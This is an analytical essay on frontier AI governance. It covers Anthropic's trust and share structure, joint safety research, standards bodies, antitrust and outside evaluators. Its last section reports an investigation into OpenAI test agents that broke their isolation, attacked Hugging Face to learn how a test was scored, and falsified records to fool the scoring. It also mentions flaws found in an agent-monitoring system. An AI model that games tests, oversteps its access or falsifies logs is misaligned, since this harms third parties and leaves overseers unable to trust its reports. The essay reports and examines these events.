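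In late 2023 the trust had chosen one of Anthropic's five directors. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that its appointees now made up a majority of the board. Outsiders could not easily tell who belonged to that majority. Kingston first assumed that it included Chris Liddell, a former White House official whose appointment Anthropic had announced in February without mentioning the trust. He later thought it more likely that the company was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. By Kingston's count, the majority ended after a little over five weeks, when the director Jay Kreps left on 22 May and the board was down to three trust appointees and three other directors.

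Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could also end the trust and remove its directors. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and note that its full details were not public. AI Lab Watch had complained in 2024 that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried thinks the kill switch is what makes the arrangement workable, because guardians who can lose their positions will back off before they do too much damage. He is probably right about its effect. But he and Reiter accept that it also makes the guardians less able to protect the mission, since protection matters most when safety costs investors a great deal.

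### What survived the stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to Mint. The day before, critics had published the MisAnthropic Statement, which accused the company of weakening its safety pledges (Exame, 2026). Anthropic remained a public benefit corporation, and the trust kept its power to elect most of the board. The main change was that the founders gained a large new block of votes. The table lists the five classes of stock, based on two accounts of the prospectus, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

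| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share, and 49.9% of the votes on general matters in total |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders control | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, and generally has no other vote |
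| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No general vote |

Public investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters, however many shares they buy. Anthropic justifies this by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Stewardship theorists, who are willing to trust a well-motivated manager, might accept that description, but agency theorists would ask who oversees the stewards.

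Anthropic's founders can overrule the company's trust if employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing that contains the prospectus. If he is right, the people who can set aside the trust, the most obvious internal check, include the managers it is meant to oversee. Employees get special votes mostly according to how many shares they have pledged to charity, so they may care less about the share price than ordinary investors do, but they still work for the founders.

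The founders also have influence over the board's committees. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the one requiring an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust's power over the board is meant to make the board more independent of commercial pressure, but it has also allowed a senior manager to help choose directors.

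Anthropic also set up a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. The 2026 Accord, a voluntary agreement between leading developers and the White House, calls for this kind of committee too. Narasimhan, at least, comes from an industry in which companies must convince an outside regulator before they sell a product. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but the published accounts do not describe Anthropic's as having that power.

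The balance should shift towards the trust once enough founders have left. Their special share then expires, and the board splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects this to happen only well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates "the singularity", when humans lose control of AI progress, so the trust may become strongest too late to matter much.

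### Whether guardians make a difference

Critics usually say that guardians do too little because they give in to investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, and their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Investors and several US states retaliated against Unilever, which lost billions of dollars in market value. As a result of the directors' decision, Unilever in 2022 gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel permanently, although the directors had wanted to stop those sales.

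Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and many of the people most concerned about safety left. The comparison is less convincing than they suggest. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted a specific outcome and got its opposite, but nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if its directors had not tried to remove Altman. Some of the safety researchers who left OpenAI also continued that work elsewhere. Three companies are a small sample, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. He and Reiter do not claim to know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society overall, but they do show that a guardian with great legal power can still lose badly if it acts without enough support inside the company.

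xAI, the developer of Grok, offers another test of guardians because it has none. SpaceX owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, and SpaceX's listing concentrated power in its chief executive, Elon Musk. No foundation or trust can override him on behalf of a mission. When xAI dropped the capability thresholds from its safety framework, it had no guardian who might have objected.

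Anthropic had a trust in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the change, thought it not worth fighting, or been unable to prevent it. None of these possibilities suggests that the trust can be relied on to guarantee specific promises. However, Anthropic and OpenAI, the only AI companies Fried and Reiter know of with guardians of this kind, had the two highest scores in the comparison of twelve safety frameworks. This may only mean that founders who worry about safety tend both to write detailed rules and to set up trusts.

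There is therefore a fairly good case that governance structures protect a company's purpose from outside investors. Anthropic went public without giving them control, and two states made OpenAI preserve its Foundation's power. There is much less evidence that either company's oversight bodies can restrain its managers. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement had yet to be tested, and OpenAI's safety committee is not publicly known to have vetoed anything.

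### Staff as a second check

Employees often know about a problem before any director does, because they train the models and run the tests. They also have more bargaining power than most workers, but in November 2023 OpenAI's staff used it against the board responsible for guarding the company's mission. The staff held valuable equity, and their threat to leave helped reinstate the chief executive and protect the company's valuation. Fried and Reiter cite a legal argument that employees paid in equity are "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the social mission.

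Resigning is the clearest way for an employee to show that their safety concerns are sincere. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, left in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do, and Leike went to Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up that money makes his sincerity harder to doubt, though it doesn't make his forecast right. A resignation can also make the company less careful, because the person who leaves can no longer object from inside or see what the company is doing.

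Mrinank Sharma, who once led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote an open letter to former colleagues in November 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, quote him recalling that staff described themselves as "underwater, swamped, drowning". He argued that people in this state cannot reason clearly, and that the way they build the technology affects what they build. A safety committee with a veto over releases would struggle to act on this complaint, because Sharma was objecting to the pace of the work, which managers set, rather than to any one release.

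Other Anthropic employees have questioned the company's pace without leaving. Hashim and colleagues quote the journalist Jasmine Sun, who reported that some staff asked whether the company should stop training better models even if competitors carried on. Dario Amodei rejected the suggestion and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. It counts in Anthropic's favour that employees could ask, but the person who answered them was the one whose decision they were questioning.

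Whistleblower channels let staff raise concerns without going through the chief executive. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could help with the problem OpenAI's directors described after 2023, because a board would depend less on what the chief executive chose to tell it.

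Staff are most effective as a check when they can point to a clear danger or breach, but the companies' rules often make a breach hard to identify. For example, an engineer who thought Astra's safeguards were too weak for release could not show that OpenAI had broken its rules, because those rules set no minimum for how often the model must refuse.

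## How joint research is expected to make AI safe and useful

Frontier developers hope to agree on minimum safeguards by doing safety research together. An engineer who doubts a company's safeguards could then cite that minimum to support the concern. Developers also expect joint research to let them release abilities that would otherwise be too dangerous to offer to anyone.

Suppose one company finds that its new model can discover flaws in hospital software. It warns its rivals, whose next models will probably be able to do the same. The companies then agree on a test for this ability, so that their scores are comparable, and on the safeguards that any model above a certain score must have. Finally, they give access to people who will use the ability well, such as the engineers who maintain the software and can repair the flaws before criminals find them.

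Any of these steps can fail. A company may keep its discovery quiet because it is embarrassing or commercially valuable. The test may miss what matters, or become inadequate as models improve. A company can agree to a safeguard and then not install it, and the agreement doesn't bind companies outside the group. If the ability spreads before the flaws are repaired, criminals will be able to use it to exploit them.

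### Sharing knowledge of a danger

In 2016, Amazon, DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft and other technology companies made an early attempt at joint work by setting up a nonprofit called the Partnership on AI. It also admitted charities, universities and news organisations, and by 2024 it had 126 partners in 16 countries. The Partnership published guidance on matters such as releasing large models safely, which members did not have to follow, and in 2020 it started a public database of AI incidents. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned that year, complaining that civil society had a shrinking role and that the Partnership had not changed how its member companies behaved.

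The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, is a much narrower group. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it had six member firms, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. The Forum divides its work into biological, cyber and nuclear risks, the security of the models themselves, and safety frameworks. Its technical reports describe how developers carry out tasks such as assessing a model's capabilities or choosing safeguards, so that members can compare methods. As with the Partnership's guidance, members do not have to change their practices in response.

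The Forum's most distinctive project is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Members can tell each other about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. They can warn each other about people trying to steal or manipulate models. They can also share evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

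Rival developers have good reason to share jailbreaks. They train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a public disaster at one company would hurt them all. Warning each other also takes little effort and reveals few commercial secrets. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling questions that could come from either a legitimate scientist or an attacker.

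This is useful work, but the Forum gave no figures for how much its members had shared, and no example of a safeguard that a member had changed as a result. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as voluntary. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the agreement's full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how anyone enforces it. Some secrecy is justified, since a published collection of jailbreaks would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the number of warnings members send each other or the rules on when they must send one.

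Developers probably share information most readily when safety and commercial interest coincide. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to exchange methods of detecting Chinese companies that were copying their models. Copying can be a safety problem, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also takes customers from the companies. A developer that finds an embarrassing flaw in a model it is about to launch has much less reason to tell the others.

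The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers to study risks from advanced models. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million, and its calls for proposals have covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. These grants can support people who would not or could not work for a developer. But Anthropic raised about 8,000 times that initial sum when it listed its shares, and the fund is too small to determine who chooses the research questions. The companies still do most of the research on their own models and can decide not to study something that might delay a product.

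Another objection is that safety research can make models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which did much to start the current race. Developers can fairly reply that the same method teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. A technique that makes a model do what people want usually makes it both safer and easier to sell.

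Sharing creates another risk, because the Forum's announcement said that members would exchange information about "capability advances". A company that learns what a rival's model can do also learns that the capability is achievable and where to look for it. Members can limit this risk by describing the danger without explaining how they trained the model, but they still have another reason to say as little as they can.

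### Testing each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the safety of the other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies turned off some outer safeguards, such as filters that block suspicious requests, so that testers could see how the models themselves behaved. They mainly wanted to know whether a model would misbehave given the opportunity, rather than how dangerous its abilities were.

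Each company found problems in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, including bioweapons. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's models overall. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting their developer's instructions ahead of a user's but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini did. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

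The companies deserve some credit for publishing results that made a competitor look good. A rival is also well suited to this work, because it has skilled staff, knows the common failures and has no reason to be lenient. Still, the exercise was modest. Every model was already on sale, so no release depended on the results. Each company chose its own tests and had more practice running them on its own models, so the scores do not support a strict ranking. Neither company had agreed in advance to fix any problems the other found.

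In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made a more ambitious proposal. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, he wanted rivals, including Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies, to test each other's models before release. Companies could then act on a bad result before the model reached the public. But competitors would also see products before they were on the market, and somebody would have to decide what happens when a company fails a test set by a rival that would profit from delaying the release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants common standards of measurement and a duty to fix what testers find.

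### From shared tests to common rules

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body for the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Hassabis wrote that the industry would probably provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

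The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above a certain level as a frontier model. Developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model was deceiving people or bypassing its safeguards. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

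A common body with the power to coordinate a slowdown could solve the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause alone. If the body tells every frontier developer to stop, none loses ground to the others, although developers outside its reach might still gain on them.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The government seemed interested at first. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal three days after the essay came out. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Scripps News (*Top AI companies have discussed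 creating their own standards body*).

In September the plan changed. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies were preparing to set up a body "without government oversight". They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order had not won enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Li Jia adds in a Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

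| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Yes, by federal authorities | None |
| Testing | Develops tests and works with federal agencies and national laboratories to run them | Supports outside testing; the organisers had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself |
| Other work | Encourages good practice in security and staff vetting | Sets rules for reporting incidents and certifies auditors |
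| Models covered | Any above the benchmark, open or closed, from any country | Probably not Meta's or many open-source models at first, unless they reach the threshold |
| Consequence of failing | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not specified |

SAFA would still improve on twelve separate frameworks if it produced one definition of a dangerous capability and one set of tests. A company might also find it harder to loosen a rule quietly, since the rule would no longer belong to that company alone. But Hassabis's proposal relied on the government to make the standards binding. Without government backing, members would need to give SAFA the power to punish them, and a company that disliked a decision might be able to leave.

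Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that the body will be too powerful. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Gomez has an interest here, as Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues compared, and stricter common rules would probably cost it more than they would cost OpenAI. But his question about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect is fair. Large developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out, and most startups don't.

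Hassabis's partial answer is to exempt every model below the frontier. That protects most startups until they become good enough to compete, when they must pass tests that their established rivals helped to design. An independent board and secret tests would reduce the problem, so the board's membership matters a good deal. Li reports that the organisers had considered Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser, for senior posts. They had also discussed Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, once a trustee of Anthropic's trust, as scientific advisers. The organisers had not yet contacted some of the people under consideration.

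The companies may also struggle to agree. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that there was "no consensus among them" on standards, although he thought them better qualified than Congress to work out the details. When the three companies began planning the new organisation, they already had one for frontier AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum. Li quotes a sceptic who had worked with the Forum and said that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry.

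### Whether competition law allows it

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as a promise among competitors to produce less. Good intentions aren't usually a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

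In September 2026, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver to let frontier developers coordinate on safety, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI disagreed that the companies needed one. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* that companies in other industries, such as airlines, had long helped each other with safety.

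Most competition officials who have commented agree with Lehane, though for different reasons. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects similar views from other officials. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that real safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered a meeting to any developer with a specific concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

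Companies face little antitrust risk when they share only technical warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats, such as attack signatures and defences, were unlikely to break competition law. Prices, output and business plans are much more sensitive. The Forum's agreement looks a lot like the exchanges described in the statement, and so would a common test for bioweapons knowledge. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

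A joint slowdown is much harder to defend. Developers who agree to delay their next models are agreeing on output and release dates, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether they may. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put this case to a group of contributors in November, and one of the answers it offered them was that no exemption is needed because existing principles can already identify genuine, narrow safety cooperation. That may be true, but a judge might take years to decide whether a particular agreement qualifies.

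The legal risk is real because private parties can sue regardless of what officials think. In September, four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Several chief executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but a cautious company lawyer who reads the complaint may well advise against the next joint meeting.

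This also explains most of the disagreement between Amodei and Lehane. Lehane was talking about existing discussions, which seem to have been about standards, while Amodei also wants companies to coordinate their pace. The exemption Congress has considered would do little to help Amodei. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their models. Their proposal has reportedly become part of an annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. It protects information sharing, the part of joint safety work that already carries the least legal risk.

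Kanter makes the stronger argument that companies do not need to coordinate at all to sell safe products. A developer can slow down whenever it likes, but it can't ensure on its own that its rivals will too, and assurances between rivals are suspect under competition law. A government order requiring every developer to meet the same safety standard would remove both problems, since the developers would not need to agree to anything.

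### Giving defenders a head start

Some dangerous abilities are also valuable. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief exploit it or help the bank repair it. With restricted release, a developer gives such a model to chosen defenders first, so they can fix as many flaws as possible before attackers have anything similar.

In April 2026 Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to share Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access for defensive work to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, and promised to report within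 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The results are impressive and partly checkable, because the software's maintainers can confirm each flaw. However, they had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic announced the programme. A model can find flaws much faster than volunteers can check reports, write repairs and persuade everyone to install them. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer people are.

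OpenAI planned to use its Daybreak programme to widen access to Astra and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards. Security engineers often need help that the public version refuses to give, because people may not take a flaw seriously until someone proves it is exploitable.

Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months similar cyber abilities could be in open-source models that no government can control. If he is right, defenders have limited time to use their advantage, and a hospital loses some of that time each month it waits for access. Releasing the model to everyone at once would end the wait but also give attackers the same tool. A short period of restricted access therefore seems better than full release or no release, provided the defenders who need the model most can get it.

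That is doubtful while developers choose the defenders. Anthropic's named partners were mostly large American companies that already had good security teams. This choice is partly sensible, since a repair to a widely used browser protects all its users. But it does less for a water company with old custom software, or for a developer in a country where Anthropic has few customers. Early access is also a commercial benefit, and the companies that receive it may be the developer's investors or best clients.

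Governments have begun to take part in these choices, but this has not made them much more open. Axios reports that OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners vetted by the US government at first, and released it publicly after testing and negotiations with the Commerce Department. OpenAI hoped to avoid what had happened to Anthropic, whose most powerful models the government had frozen overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Published rules on who qualifies, and a way to appeal, would help more than moving the decision from a company to an official.

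### A joint warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, urged organisations to change their encryption and recommended the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The National Security Agency had called for a faster move the same day. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports the agency's warning that attackers are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so waiting for a working quantum computer would be too late.

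Anthropic had just published four papers produced with unreleased Claude models while testing their abilities. One described a faster way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic says in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) that the method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and that it is far slower than existing attacks at the sizes in use. Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers before publishing. Mint's *Anthropic's AI research rattles encryption debate* reports that IBM, which helped develop both standards, agreed that the attack was not practical but cautioned that later improvements could make it more effective.

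Moving to the recommended new standards is still the better choice despite the possible weakness just found in them, because that weakness remains theoretical, while a large quantum computer would break much of the encryption in use today. The research also shows how hard it is to separate safety work from capability. By testing whether its models could threaten encryption, Anthropic added to what is publicly known about attacking it.

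Much of the hoped-for process worked here. Researchers found a possible danger, outside experts examined it, and rival companies then backed the same defence. But outsiders still couldn't see all of the evidence. The National Security Agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but it also said, with two other agencies, that AI posed no immediate and widespread threat to encryption. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which signed the statement, wrote that the companies had been briefed on "something" and could not yet give all the details. He may have been referring to more than Anthropic's papers.

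People can reasonably follow this advice without knowing what he meant. The US and Britain already wanted organisations to make the change by the start of 2031, so moving sooner adds relatively little burden even if the warning turns out to be exaggerated. The statement was also easy for the companies to sign, because they were asking other people to upgrade their systems and no signatory had to hold back a model.

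## Outside testers, auditors and embedded evaluators

A developer that cannot publish its evidence can still show it to an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests models or checks developers' safety claims and reports on what it finds. How informative the report is depends on the terms the evaluator worked under. A company that picks the evaluator, limits what it sees and edits what it publishes can get a reassuring report even if the evaluator is honest.

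### Four kinds of outside check

Testing a model before release shows what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Auditing shows whether a company followed its own rules, such as whether staff ran the tests that its safety framework requires. Compliance doesn't determine whether a model is safe, because the rules may be too weak to prevent harm, and a model may be harmless even if the company ignored them. An incident investigation looks for the cause of something that has already gone wrong. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can study a model during training.

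The table gives typical terms, drawn mostly from recent work at OpenAI.

| Check | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer | Governments fund their own testers; some nonprofits take no fee but use the developer's computing | The model, sometimes including its private reasoning | A report that the developer may have to approve | No |
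| Audit | The developer | No settled practice in AI; companies pay their own financial auditors | Documents and methods within an agreed scope | Whatever the contract allows | No |
| Incident investigation | The developer, by invitation | As for testing | Records the developer hands over, and some staff | A report from which the developer can cut non-public information | No |
| Embedded evaluation | The developer, which may also vet individuals | Varies | Selected models, records and staff | As for investigations, and sometimes nothing about unreleased models | No, though some can complain to a committee that can |

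METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR had accepted a similar condition in an earlier review that came closer to an audit. In that review, METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to cross the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. METR made 17 recommendations, but it called the scope "intentionally narrow" and did not check whether OpenAI followed the framework as a whole. The 2026 Accord calls for an external auditor, but full audits of that kind have developed more slowly than testing.

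Government testers don't depend on developers for funding. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), in 2025 CAISI found two flaws that the company had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. Because the agreements are voluntary, OpenAI can end this testing whenever it chooses.

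None of the evaluators in the table can hold back a model. They influence a developer mainly through what they tell its leaders and the public, so it matters a great deal who controls what they publish.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising OpenAI's help with the investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role fairly quickly once it knew, but Hugging Face had told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, which is more worrying.

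OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment and agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI had added one of these, about whether the design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour.

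The investigators' access improved over time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When drafts of the report described gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had communicated with each other. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They estimated that they ended up with a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for filling the gaps, and it also had a good reason to do so, because the investigators were going to publish them.

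Wijk and colleagues concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to fake success. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, even though they recognised that this was out of bounds.

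Agents had deliberately falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to fool the test's automatic scoring rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification, so an evaluator can no longer assume that a developer's logs accurately record what its agents did, even if the developer hands over everything.

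The investigators also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an update. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented outsiders from reproducing the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and search the training data for similar cases. The agreed questions also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

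The most important question left out of the outside investigation was whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may have a good answer to that allegation, but it can't draw one from the outside investigation.

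OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report (Fortune, 2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not vouch for it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a description of the scope and terms, but the investigators could say whether the cuts mattered. They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted cut concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model.

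Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. The investigators admitted that the agents made errors and that they might not have noticed if Sol misled them. A model from another developer might have been safer, but OpenAI would then have had to send confidential records to a competitor. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) rightly treats these weaknesses as a sign that the study was incomplete, but most of what the public knows about its limits comes from the investigators' own report. The public would also know much less about the attack without that report.

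### What the companies promised and what OpenAI arranged

In September Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could notice that a safety team had skipped a test, or ask an engineer why nobody had answered a warning, without waiting to be invited in after something went wrong.

OpenAI had already tried a small version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could study internal code and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators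 had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had cut from the summary. The pilot was useful for OpenAI's security but gave outsiders little basis for judging the company.

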